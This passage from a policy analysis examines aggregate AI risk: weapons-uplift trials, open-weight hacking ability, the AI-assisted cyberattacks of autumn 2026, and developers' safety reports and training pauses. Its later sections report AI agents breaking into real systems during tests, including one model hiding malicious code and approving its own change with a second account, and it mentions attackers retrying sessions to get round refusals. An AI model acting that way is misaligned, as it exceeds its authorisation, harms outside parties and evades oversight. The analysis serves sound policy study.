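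AI raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, a factor of about 3.5. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate (range 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio. Novices with AI beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four tests with expert scores. Nearly 90% of the participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards.

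The models often scored higher alone than novices did with their help, so these novices did not get all the help the models could give. People with more practice might gain more. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that people with basic university training in biology may benefit more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. It also suggests that the two trials, taken together, show that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work.

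#### Amazon's trial

Amazon ran a much larger trial on one of its own models before release. Gupta and colleagues, who include Amazon staff and outside specialists, asked 527 people with limited training to plan attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Nobody carried out any part of a plan. Experts scored the plans without knowing which ones AI had helped to write.

Some participants planned without the model, some planned with it from the start, and some wrote a plan without it and then revised it with the model's help. Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as "material" only if AI improved a score for both new and revised plans. Both improvements had to be statistically significant and at least 10% of the scale.

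The model crossed this test's threshold only for radiological weapons. Experts rated 19% of the AI-assisted biological plans as containing expert-level instruction, but those plans were not materially better than the ones people wrote with a search engine. Amazon then added safeguards for the radiological domain, and in repeat tests the model no longer crossed the threshold.

#### A trial against another developer's model

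Reflection AI chose a different control group for Beam. Ten people in the role of novice attackers used Beam for a planning exercise without laboratory work, and ten others used Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. The Beam group averaged 0.4 and the Kimi K3 group 6.6. The size of the gap is very uncertain because the groups were so small and the data included an outlier, but Reflection AI found no sign that Beam gave novices more help than a model they could already download.

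### Changing the control group

These trials would probably have had different results if the control groups had used other tools. The last column of the table is a judgement about the likely direction of the change, since nobody ran the trials with both sets of tools.

| Trial | Control group | Group with AI | Likely effect of the other choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Internet, AI blocked | Models from three developers | With older AI models in the control group, a small gain would shrink further |
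| Zhang and colleagues | Internet, no AI | Models from several developers | With older AI models in the control group, most of the gain could vanish |
| Gupta and colleagues | Search engine | One Amazon model | With a rival's chatbot in the control group, the radiological uplift could vanish |
| Reflection AI | Kimi K3 | Beam | With only the internet in the control group, Beam might turn out to help novices |

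In the computer-based trial, accuracy rose from 5% to 17%, an uplift of 12 points. If the control group had used slightly older AI models and scored 15%, the uplift would have been 2 points, even though the people with the newest models would have been just as capable.

One problem in that trial shows how a better-equipped control group can erase a difference. Zhang and colleagues gave everyone the scientific paper the problem was based on. The control group then scored 0.58 and the group with AI 0.53, a gap too small to count as a real difference. On other tasks, the AI may have helped partly by finding the right source. The researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions for this problem, so its result is less reliable than the others.

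The choice of control group also affects safeguards. Amazon's framework leaves open whether the "existing tools" it compares its models with include other companies' AI. In this trial the control group's tools did not include it, and Amazon found a reason to strengthen its safeguards against radiological weapons. If the control group had used a rival's model that was as helpful as Amazon's, Amazon would have measured no uplift and could have released its model unchanged.

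A control group without AI provides a pre-AI baseline, and one with the existing models provides a post-AI baseline. A trial could include both by giving one group only the internet, a second group the internet and the best existing models, and a third group all of these plus the new model. Adding an internet-only group to Reflection AI's trial would show whether Beam and Kimi K3 are equally harmless or equally helpful to attackers.

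Control groups without AI are becoming harder to create. Search engines now put AI-written summaries above their results, and both Zhang and colleagues and Hong and colleagues had to switch these off or block them. Even so, 4 of the 76 people in the laboratory trial's control group reported using AI tools occasionally. Keeping AI from the control group makes the comparison cleaner but less realistic, because a real attacker would have access to AI models.

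### What the experiments leave out

All of these experiments use stand-ins for an attack. In the laboratory trial, participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they worked on separate steps instead of one continuous project. Amazon's experts estimated how likely a written plan was to succeed. The tested models also become outdated quickly. The laboratory trial ended in August 2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against using it as an estimate of the worst case. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* points out that software that lets a model plan and use tools can make it more capable than the model alone, so AI agents could widen the gap between these results and the actual risk.

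The trials also measure ability per person. Aggregate risk depends on how many people try to cause harm and how many of them have a capable model, and an experiment that gives every participant a model cannot measure those numbers. The trials don't cover accidents or loss of control either.

None of these experiments isolates the joint effect of several developers' models. Hong and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues came closest by comparing people who had several developers' models with people who had none. They can estimate what the whole set of models adds, but not whether the set is more dangerous than the best model in it, because no group had only one developer's models. Most other uplift studies tested a single model.

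Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt showed in 2024 that models can be more harmful in combination than any one of them is alone, a finding that Williams and colleagues cite. This is a reason to expect different results from testing models together than from testing each one separately.

To find out whether novices benefit from such combinations, researchers would need at least four groups: one with no AI, one with developer A's models, one with developer B's models, and one with both. If 6.6% of people succeed without AI, as in the laboratory trial, each group would need about 320 people for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate at the usual 5% significance level. That is nearly 1,300 people in total, more than eight times as many as in the laboratory trial. Detecting a small extra effect from combining the models would take even more people.

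## What happened as capable models spread in 2025 and 2026

By late 2026, at least six developers had models at or near the frontier. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google kept the trained parameters of their best models private, though OpenAI published those of a weaker model, gpt-oss. Three Chinese companies, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.AI, trailed them by months and published the parameters of their best models. A looser definition would add Reflection AI as a seventh developer.

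Open-weight developers came closer to the leaders in general ability than in hacking. In spring 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 54 on an index that the testing firm Artificial Analysis compiles from ten tests. That was the highest score of any open-weight model, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 60, according to *Kimi K2.6 matches open Qwen3.6 Max and DeepSeek V4*. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released that summer, scored close to the leading Western models on popular benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026).

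The UK's AI Security Institute found that the gap in hacking ability between open and closed models was shrinking. On 70 tests of specific skills, Z.AI's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro did about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. The gap was somewhat longer on simulated attacks with many steps. These figures come from *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026), which quotes the Institute. Clark co-founded Anthropic and so has a stake in the comparison, but the Institute made the measurements.

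British and US government evaluators then ran Kimi K3 through one of those simulated attacks, which starts with scouting a network and ends with stealing its data. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the leading US models step 28.5, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at hacking as of June, had reached step 11. The later steps are harder, so step counts are not proportional to skill. NIST, the US standards agency, is also less certain of its overall estimate for Kimi K3 than of those for other models, because the Kimi K3 estimate rests on a single benchmark of 41 tasks. Still, a developer that compared its new model with the best open one would have found it easier to claim low marginal risk in August than in June.

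Closed models may also make open models more capable. Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable, a practice called distillation. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* finds some support for the accusation in Kimi K3's weak hacking results, but it remains unproven. If it is true, some of the risk from Kimi K3 comes from Fable, even though Anthropic never published Fable's weights. An assessment of Fable that covered only its own users would miss that risk.

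### What developers compared their releases with

Developers of open-weight models have repeatedly pointed to what was already available. Four releases show how the comparisons changed.

| Release | What the developer compared it with | What the developer concluded |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's gpt-oss, August 2025 | Its own o3 and three open models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2 | Unlikely to advance significantly what open models can do in biology |
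| Moonshot's Kimi K3, July 2026 | The closed models Claude Fable 5 and GPT 5.6 Sol | Overall performance still behind both |
| Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, October 2026 | Closed models public for at least three months | Does not extend the frontier of hacking ability |
| Reflection AI's Beam, November 2026 | Twelve open models, including gpt-oss, and Kimi K3 in a trial with people | Adds no risk beyond what already exists |

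The baseline moved in practice as older releases became the comparison for newer ones. Kimi K2 was the comparison for gpt-oss, and gpt-oss and Kimi K3 were then the comparisons for Beam.

It is much less clear that each release made the next one possible. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) states that the model "still trails" its closed rivals, but this describes quality and is not a safety argument. Moonshot justified Kimi K3.1 Pro mainly by comparing it with closed models, not with earlier open releases. OpenAI had found gpt-oss to be below its fixed threshold, and might have published it even if no rival had released anything. The comparisons also covered different dangers, biology for Reflection AI and hacking for Moonshot.

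A company may also publish weights for commercial reasons and look for a comparison to justify the release afterwards. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution explains in Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot can still sell subscriptions and paid access to a model whose weights are public. Showing that one release led to another would require evidence that the developer would have held its model back without the earlier release. None of the four comparisons provides that evidence.

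### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and published the weights in early November. It is Kimi K3 with much more reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and learns from successful attempts. Moonshot's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports a score of 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of AI agents on realistic coding tasks. GPT-6 Astra scored 58.2% and Claude Opus 5.5 66.4%.

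During this training, the model became steadily better at breaking into software, although nobody had set out to teach it that. Moonshot traced the skill to security content in the general training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. Before the open release, Moonshot removed security-related material from both stages and kept the general coding tasks (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

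Moonshot then measured the effect with an internal test that uses recently disclosed flaws in programs such as the Linux kernel, with the usual protections switched on. The model receives the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and has three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. The released model solved 81% of the tasks. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores of the models in the table.

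| Baseline | Baseline's score | Released Kimi K3.1 Pro against that baseline |
|---|---|---|
| The same model trained without the cuts | 90.5% | 9.5 points lower |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, an open-weight rival | 85.7% | 4.7 points lower |
| Kimi K3, three months earlier | 33.3% | 47.7 points higher |

All three differences are correct, but they support opposite descriptions of the release. Moonshot's cuts removed about a sixth of the gain from the extra training (9.5 of 57.2 points) and doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. Yet the model people can download solved more than twice as many of these tasks as Moonshot's previous release.

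Without the cuts, Kimi K3.1 Pro would have beaten V4.1-Flash by 4.8 points and become the stronger open model on this test. Moonshot said it did not want open weights to extend the frontier of hacking ability. Comparison with other developers' models gave Moonshot a reason to add a safeguard, whereas the competitor clauses in safety frameworks give companies a reason to remove one.

A well-funded attacker may be able to undo some of the cuts by retraining Kimi K3.1 Pro for hacking, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss in its tests, using the kind of material that Moonshot left out. For that attacker, 90.5% may be a better guide than 81%. Other attackers could use V4.1-Flash instead, so one developer's restraint lowers total risk less than it lowers that developer's own score.

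Maier points out that outsiders cannot check Moonshot's most important comparison because the company used its own test. Maier still values the experiment because developers rarely train a model with and without a safeguard and publish both results. Other developers could run similar experiments.

If Moonshot made its three-month comparison a rule, it would delay the spread of hacking ability but would not limit how far that ability rises. If closed models improved by ten points a quarter, open models could improve at the same rate, one quarter later. Moonshot argues that ability should spread gradually, and a delay does give defenders time to find and fix flaws with the closed models first. But closed models keep improving. On 1 December, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported that two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test the AI Security Institute had built, according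 to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). Once those models had been on public sale for three months, an open model with the same ability would satisfy Moonshot's comparison.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

By February 2026, Bengio and colleagues had found growing evidence that AI was being used in real cyberattacks, much of it from AI companies' own analyses. In June, the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of English-speaking countries, warned that frontier AI could transform cyber operations within months. Software makers then issued patches at record rates, but no comparable rise in attacks had appeared by 22 September (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*).

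On 24 November, three NCSC officials described "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The attackers used software, mostly built for security testers, that lets a language model plan and carry out a break-in. They paired it with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell unauthorised access to AI models. The officials said these tools worked faster, searched more exhaustively and cost little to run.

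Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike said it was tracking dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to AI agents. Older open models such as DeepSeek's, whose safeguards are easy to overcome, were enough for some of them. If the model refused, the attacker could start a new session and try again. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina in which the attacker named the target and asked for a way in. The agent found and exploited a flaw within 90 minutes.

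The most common of the attack programs was Artex, which anyone could download. In an alert reproduced in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026), the FBI reported that criminals and others had used it since at least August against banks, governments, hospitals and manufacturers. In South Korea, attackers took the personal information of about 67,000 people from financial institutions. Some intrusions went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. Artex's developer withdrew the program in October, but copies, modified versions and a commercial edition kept circulating, as copies of a published model would.

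Artex and a language model are more dangerous together than separately, so a developer that tests its model alone would miss much of the risk. Even a test with the best attack software available would not cover programs that appear after the model's release.

On 5 December the FBI warned of AI-enabled campaigns that had targeted government, law enforcement and other critical sectors worldwide since at least October. It did not name the attackers or announce any arrests. Earlier that week the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools, according to *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026).

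### What the figures measure

Reuters surveyed 16 security firms, which reported increases in breaches of between 30% and 100%. Some had turned away victims because they lacked staff, according to Kobie (2026), in *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity*. Headlines that breaches had doubled reflect only the top of that range. The firms blamed AI, though not unanimously, and they have a commercial interest in the figures because they sell protection against these attacks.

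| Evidence | What somebody counted or observed | What somebody inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters survey | 30% to 100% more breaches at 16 firms | AI caused the increase |
| NCSC, 24 November | More reports of attacks with AI tools, described in words | Cheap open models and resold access made the attacks faster and cheaper |
| FBI, November alert | More than 1,600 Artex control panels exposed on the internet | Artex lets people with little skill run complex attacks |
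| FBI and CISA, December | Campaigns since October and "numerous" responses | AI makes breaches easier |

Researchers can't tell from a count of breaches how many needed AI. Counting Artex control panels doesn't measure attacks either, since some panels may belong to security testers and others sit behind firewalls where researchers can't see them. The NCSC's evidence concerns AI-assisted attacks directly, but it depends on victims noticing and reporting the use of AI. Current tools generate a lot of conspicuous network activity, so investigators can spot them more easily than a careful human intruder. Publicity may also have made investigators look harder.

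These figures are not enough to attribute the rise to one model's release. The NCSC dates the rise from September, so Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out in November, did not start it. Kimi K3 and Artex fit the timing better, but they appeared within weeks of each other, and CrowdStrike found evidence that older DeepSeek models were often good enough. When attackers run an open model on their own machines, its developer has no logs to examine. Attackers who buy resold access may be using a closed model, so open release alone doesn't explain the attacks.

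Even a complete record of which model each attacker used would not show how much difference each model made. If 40 of 100 attackers used Kimi K3, we still wouldn't know how many of the 40 would have used a DeepSeek model instead. Comparing the number of attacks before and after a release doesn't isolate that model's effect either when several models, new attack software and a wave of patches arrive in the same months. The evidence supports a conclusion about the combined effect: by autumn 2026, widely available models and attack tools had together made known kinds of attack cheaper, and officials saw more of them.

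### Defenders and the case for openness

The NCSC's own account gives reason to blame AI for only part of the harm. Its officials wrote that none of the weaknesses were new and that ordinary good security practice could prevent nearly everything they had seen. Apart from speed and scale, the tools gave attackers nothing that a typical attacker lacked. On this view, attacks usually succeeded because victims had left old flaws unfixed.

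Scale can still raise the total harm greatly. Suppose 1,000 organisations have left the same flaw open, and attackers working by hand reach ten of them a month. If attackers using automated tools reach 100 a month, the harm rises tenfold even though every attack uses a familiar method. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, similarly said that attackers could now find and exploit at scale the weaknesses that organisations had previously tolerated.

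Better defences protect against every developer's models, while restrictions on a single model cover only that model. Once an organisation repairs a flaw, it is protected against any model that would exploit it, including those already in circulation, and nobody has to work out how much risk each developer added. Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director at the US National Security Agency, has compared the coming years to a forest fire that does widespread damage but also clears the brush that makes such fires dangerous.

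Defenders use AI too, including open models. Moonshot argues that open access helps teams check old code that rarely gets a security review. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used open-weight models to defend itself, according to The Decoder. But Dave Chismon, an NCSC technology chief, expects AI to help attackers more in the short term, because nobody can yet rely on autonomous defence. The rush to fix flaws that AI had found also appears to have contributed to a series of technology outages in the US, Johnson reports.

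Open models have benefits beyond security. A company can run one on its own computers, adapt it to its work and keep using it whatever the developer later decides. Researchers can study it directly, and countries without a leading developer gain access to advanced AI on terms that no foreign company controls. However, the openness is partial. Scientific American notes that a developer may publish weights but keep its training data and methods private, which leaves users unsure what the model contains.

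Such benefits may justify accepting more risk, but most do not reduce it. Only those that help defenders belong in a calculation of total risk. Nobody has yet measured the benefits and the attacks of autumn 2026 in a common unit, so any claim about whether the benefits of openness outweigh its harms rests on judgement.

The companies that warn most loudly about open models also have money at stake. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, notes that the large US developers are raising the alarm just as cheaper Chinese open-weight models erode their commercial advantage. It therefore makes sense to check their claims against sources that sell no models, such as the AI Security Institute, which sees "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse" in the growing hacking ability of open models.

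## What leading developers did under competitive pressure

Leading companies can raise total risk if they weaken their safeguards because a rival has weaker ones. The most direct evidence of this would be a developer publicly invoking its competitor clause, which none appears to have done by early December 2026.

OpenAI had an obvious occasion to compare itself with rivals in September 2026, when it rated Astra at the Critical level for cybersecurity and therefore had to meet the strictest requirements in its framework. It justified the coming release by the strength of its own safeguards and did not mention any rival's. Anthropic also kept a restriction that a comparison with rivals might have helped it drop. It offers its Mythos 5 model by invitation only, while the public gets Fable 5, which has the same trained parameters but blocks more requests. In *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*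 (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger gives the opinion that GLM 5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.AI, is equally capable and freely available. The AI Security Institute had found that an earlier version, GLM-5.2, was months behind the best closed models.

This is only weak evidence that competitors have no influence, because a company can loosen its own requirements without invoking a clause. Anthropic's threshold for new biological and chemical weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" attackers. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), it now covers only AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. Anthropic says its models may give relevant attackers significant help but do not meet the new threshold, so they might have crossed the old one. Nothing links the new wording to a rival.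 The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects that if a model that seems harmless crosses a leading developer's threshold, the developer will change the threshold or find another way around it.

### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) was the first under version 3 of its policy. For each kind of catastrophic risk, Anthropic set out to estimate both its marginal risk, with other developers' systems as the baseline, and an "absolute" risk, meaning the risk the whole industry would impose if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's.

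The "absolute" risk figure can be far from the actual aggregate risk, because other developers may be less careful. Suppose six developers have independent risks, and Anthropic's practices leave a 0.1% chance of catastrophe. If all six behaved like Anthropic, the total would be about 0.6%. If two of the others instead ran a 1% risk each, the total would be about 2.4%. Anthropic could correctly report a marginal risk of 0.1% and an "absolute" risk of 0.6% in both cases.

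Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August. The August ratings in the table come from outside reviews of it.

| Kind of risk | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned models with access to important systems | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| Automated research and development | Very low | Low, with less confidence |
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible, later corrected to low | Low |
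| New chemical and biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

These labels have no units, and thezvi doubts that Anthropic has a strict definition separating "very low" from "low" or "medium". Nobody could add them to another company's ratings to estimate the total risk.

Marginal risk does not seem to have been decisive in February. For both kinds of weapon, Anthropic gave its marginal and absolute risk the same rating. It therefore didn't need to argue that its share was small, and its policy's special procedure for high industry-wide risk did not apply. According to thezvi, the August report again covers both measures. None of the outside reviews describes a case in which Anthropic found a high absolute risk and went ahead because its share was small.

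Anthropic instead justified continuing by pointing to the benefits. In February it concluded that its development and deployment "pass a societal cost-benefit test" because they keep the company in a position to do good. It expects to put extra effort into beneficial uses such as life sciences, make safety practices cheap enough for others to copy, and inform governments and the public about AI. According to thezvi, it reached the same conclusion in August.

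Anthropic does compare itself with rivals when it weighs benefits, counting what it adds beyond the rest of the industry. It expects this argument to carry more weight if the risks rise. The argument depends on a guess about what the industry would look like without Anthropic, and thezvi points out that the company cannot be objective about this.

#### The risk that Anthropic does not rate

Anthropic also acknowledges that it may speed up other developers, even if its own safeguards keep its direct risk low. Rivals can train on its models' outputs, learn from leaked or published ideas, or attract more investment because Anthropic has shown that the technology sells. In thezvi's view, companies push harder when they are behind, and this is strongly affecting OpenAI in particular. He doesn't measure this, but people who fell behind in the racing experiment described earlier behaved similarly.

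Anthropic is unsure whether faster progress raises or lowers risk overall. Faster progress leaves less time for safety research and for society to adapt. But Anthropic thinks that its work may preserve democracies' lead over authoritarian states, and that advanced AI may be safer if it arrives before computing hardware becomes extremely plentiful. The February report calls these effects "meaningful caveats" to its low ratings but does not rate them. This is a large omission for aggregate risk, because a model could add almost no risk directly and still bring forward several rivals' models, an effect that neither of Anthropic's two measures would include.

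The reports also give no rating for attacks on computer systems, because Anthropic's policy has no threshold for them. Yet according to ai.rud.is, these attacks drove more of the changes in the August report than anything else. They are also the area where the spread of capable models had its most visible effects in autumn 2026.

#### Outside assessments

METR reviewed the February section on automated research and found that the evidence did not adequately support the "very low" rating. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that METR considered too small and too coarse, and had counted one missing answer as a negative one. Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR still agreed with the rating because later evidence, including its own tests, suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate a key field of research.

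The August report also showed that Anthropic had misjudged its own safeguards. From May 2025 to April 2026, its filters against biological weapons did not run on the platforms where outside contractors rated and tested its models. Roughly 50,000 people had access, and they generated about 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have caught. Anthropic later used a model to search the transcripts. Its staff read the 62 flagged ones that did not come from its own teams or deliberate safety tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Still, the company corrected February's risk rating from very low to low.

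A rival comparing its safeguards with Anthropic's during those eleven months would have overestimated Anthropic's, since Anthropic did too. A company could also underestimate a competitor's safeguards if it wanted a reason to relax its own and treated a failure like this one as normal, even after the competitor had fixed it.

Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk even though it thought its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'". It cited that summer's incidents, in which models had attacked real computer systems during tests. The Next Web reports that senior people at the company argued on both sides. Thezvi was "inclined to say risk is 'medium'" but welcomed Anthropic's report because it disclosed many embarrassing failures the company could have kept to itself. The Long-Term Benefit Trust had not asked for an outside review of the report.

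### OpenAI's pause in the summer

In 2026, both leading companies slowed some of their work, though they gave different reasons and held back different things. Companies driven only by competition would be expected to keep training regardless of their test results.

| Decision | What the company held back | Duration | Its stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on models it meant to release | Two weeks | The Hugging Face incident and Astra's hacking ability |
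| OpenAI, summer | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Until 28 August | More evidence of safe behaviour and better security |
| Anthropic, August | Release of Model 2 | No plan to release | A routine exploratory model |
| Anthropic, 30 November | Training of its next model | At least six weeks | A higher standard of safety |

OpenAI's slowdown began after its own AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, during a hacking test. OpenAI disclosed the break-in in July. It stopped many research jobs that could run code or reach the internet and checked each one before restarting it. On 7 August it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model that had not taken part in the break-in.

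Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described the two pauses in training and introduced new monitoring for the company's strongest models. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors, and OpenAI did not make this expense conditional on rivals doing the same.

OpenAI did not give rivals' behaviour as a reason for the pause. The incident, the test results and the company's own framework explain it well. The framework required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests that the pause may be the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model because of its hacking ability.

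Commercial interest could also explain some of these decisions. OpenAI limited Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers and planned to give defenders wider access later. Fortune (2026) reports that the company sees sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue. Restricting access keeps the abilities from attackers but also makes them a premium product, so we can't tell from the restriction alone which motive was stronger. The training pause is better evidence of restraint because it delayed research and brought in no sales. However, OpenAI restarted its largest run only ten days after announcing that it was on hold. Competition may have influenced the timing, though OpenAI says only that the new requirements were in place.

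OpenAI's disclosure of its own failure made Anthropic more careful that summer. Anthropic began reviewing the records of its own tests on 23 July, two days after the disclosure, according to a letter from the office of US Representative Casar. A week later it reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems, the earliest in April. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to a misconfigured test environment run by an outside company. Casar's office argues in the letter that Anthropic's own systems might never have caught them. If so, the improvement came from a competitor's openness about its failure, an effect that models of racing usually leave out.

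### Model 2 and the November delay

Model 2 is weaker evidence of restraint than headlines implied. In August, Anthropic described it as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and said it had no plans to release it. But in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company said it regularly trains exploratory models it doesn't intend to release, including Model 2. Anthropic was not slowing development broadly.

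Anthropic was also using Model 2 heavily for coding and other internal work. On a test built from problems that Anthropic's researchers had already solved, the model diagnosed 62.8% of the causes, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. Keeping such a model private protects the public from misuse and prevents rivals from training on its outputs. Using it internally may also help Anthropic build the next model sooner. One analyst told Axios that if others slowed down and Anthropic did not, Anthropic would probably reach human-level AI first. Holding back a release can thus have the opposite effect on competitors from slowing development.

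A developer that assesses marginal risk by comparing its new model with publicly available ones leaves out models that other companies use only internally. If one of those models escaped control or someone stole a copy, total risk would rise without a public release that could have warned other developers.

Anthropic's announcement of 30 November is the clearer case. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would delay training its latest model by at least six weeks (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Training would start in January at the earliest (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Amodei said that no specific incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would use the time to improve security and alignment.

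InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026), a Chinese account of the announcement, lists further measures:

- Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff from improving models' abilities to safety and security, and plans to move more than 100 others.
- It has postponed the release of some new models until its filters against misuse are better.
- It will wait 14 days after training a leading model before using it in research on making later models more capable.

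The 14-day wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require. He argues that 14 days is still long enough to prevent the fastest form of self-improvement, in which each new model immediately starts work on its successor. Other research can continue during the six-week delay, so Anthropic may lose less than six weeks of its lead. InfoQ quotes some commenters who expect internal development to continue as before.

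Amodei presents these steps as voluntary, and they don't depend on what rivals do. That counts against a simple race to the bottom, in which no company slows unless the others do. Even if no single incident caused the delay, Ortutay notes that pressure on the industry had grown after models appeared to evade human instructions. Expected regulation may also have mattered, since Amodei announced the delay in an essay that proposed a law, and a company that already follows a rule can more easily argue that the rule is practical.

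Anthropic had raised $81 billion in its stock market debut on 19 November, eleven days before the announcement. The announcement therefore could not affect the offering price, and the money made a delay easier to afford. Neither fact shows that the delay was insincere, but a company with less money might not have been able to do the same.

### Signs of pressure

Amodei's reasons for not stopping altogether are clear evidence that competition affects decisions. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He also admits a conflict in Anthropic's strategy. Being ahead helps the company raise standards, because it attracts staff and customers who then push rivals to improve, but it "also accelerates the field". He reports that competitors have become more interested in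 a safety practice after a few recruits told them it was why they chose Anthropic. Competition could plausibly help in this way, but the account comes from the person whose strategy it supports.

OpenAI describes the pressure in similar terms. InfoQ reports that on the same day, OpenAI's leaders proposed common limits on capability, partly so that more careful companies wouldn't be forced to follow one that kept raising its models' abilities. These statements concern the speed of development and don't show that either company weakened a particular safeguard.

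In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, the most important change that a leading developer has explained by pointing to its rivals. But Anthropic was responding to what it expected its rivals to do, and as Williams and Freund noted, the old policy also discouraged it from admitting that a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic would therefore have had some reason to make the change even without competitors.

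On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's stock market debut, the Center for AI Safety published a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and its organisers cited the dropped commitment. By 24 November, more than 1,000 people had signed, from safety researchers to people who want AI development to go faster, so they may have had quite different reasons for signing. The signatures show distrust of Anthropic's strategy, but they don't show whether competition changed the company's safeguards.

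On 24 November, Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models, which had been hard to control in tests. Some thought the problems were fixable, and others wanted training to stop. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold models back.

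Staff have better access to the evidence than outsiders, but their fears could have several causes. If a company kept training a model that its own researchers thought unsafe, competition might be the reason, or managers might have judged the evidence differently. Anthropic announced its delay six days after the report. It could have been responding to the staff's concerns, but a decision that involved moving dozens of people probably took longer than that to prepare.

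### Whether the warnings serve the companies

Critics say the leaders are calling for a slowdown to protect their position. David Sacks, who formerly led the White House's work on AI, argues that the law Anthropic proposes would burden much smaller companies. He says its lobbyists have circulated a definition that would cover models trained with about 1% of the computing power of today's leading ones. Amodei maintains that the rules he supports would apply only to the leading companies or fall mainly on them. Others quoted by InfoQ accuse Anthropic of trying to stop competitors from following the path it took.

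Commercial interest explains the companies' proposals for law better than it explains their admissions. A rule that binds every developer can help a leader keep its lead, whereas Anthropic gives rivals time to catch up if it delays alone. Reporting that bioweapon filters were off for eleven months is bad publicity for a company that markets itself on safety. But disclosure has some commercial value, because a reputation for danger can also suggest that a product is powerful.

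Evidence from an organisation that doesn't sell AI models also supports the warnings. In late July the UK's AI Security Institute ran one hacking challenge 122 times with several models, after removing their usual safeguards and giving them internet access. In ten of the runs, a model acted against real targets on the internet, according to ai.rud.is. There were 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, a model tried to hide malicious code in a public software project and used a second account to approve its own change.

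## How ethics, courts and other industries treat many small contributions

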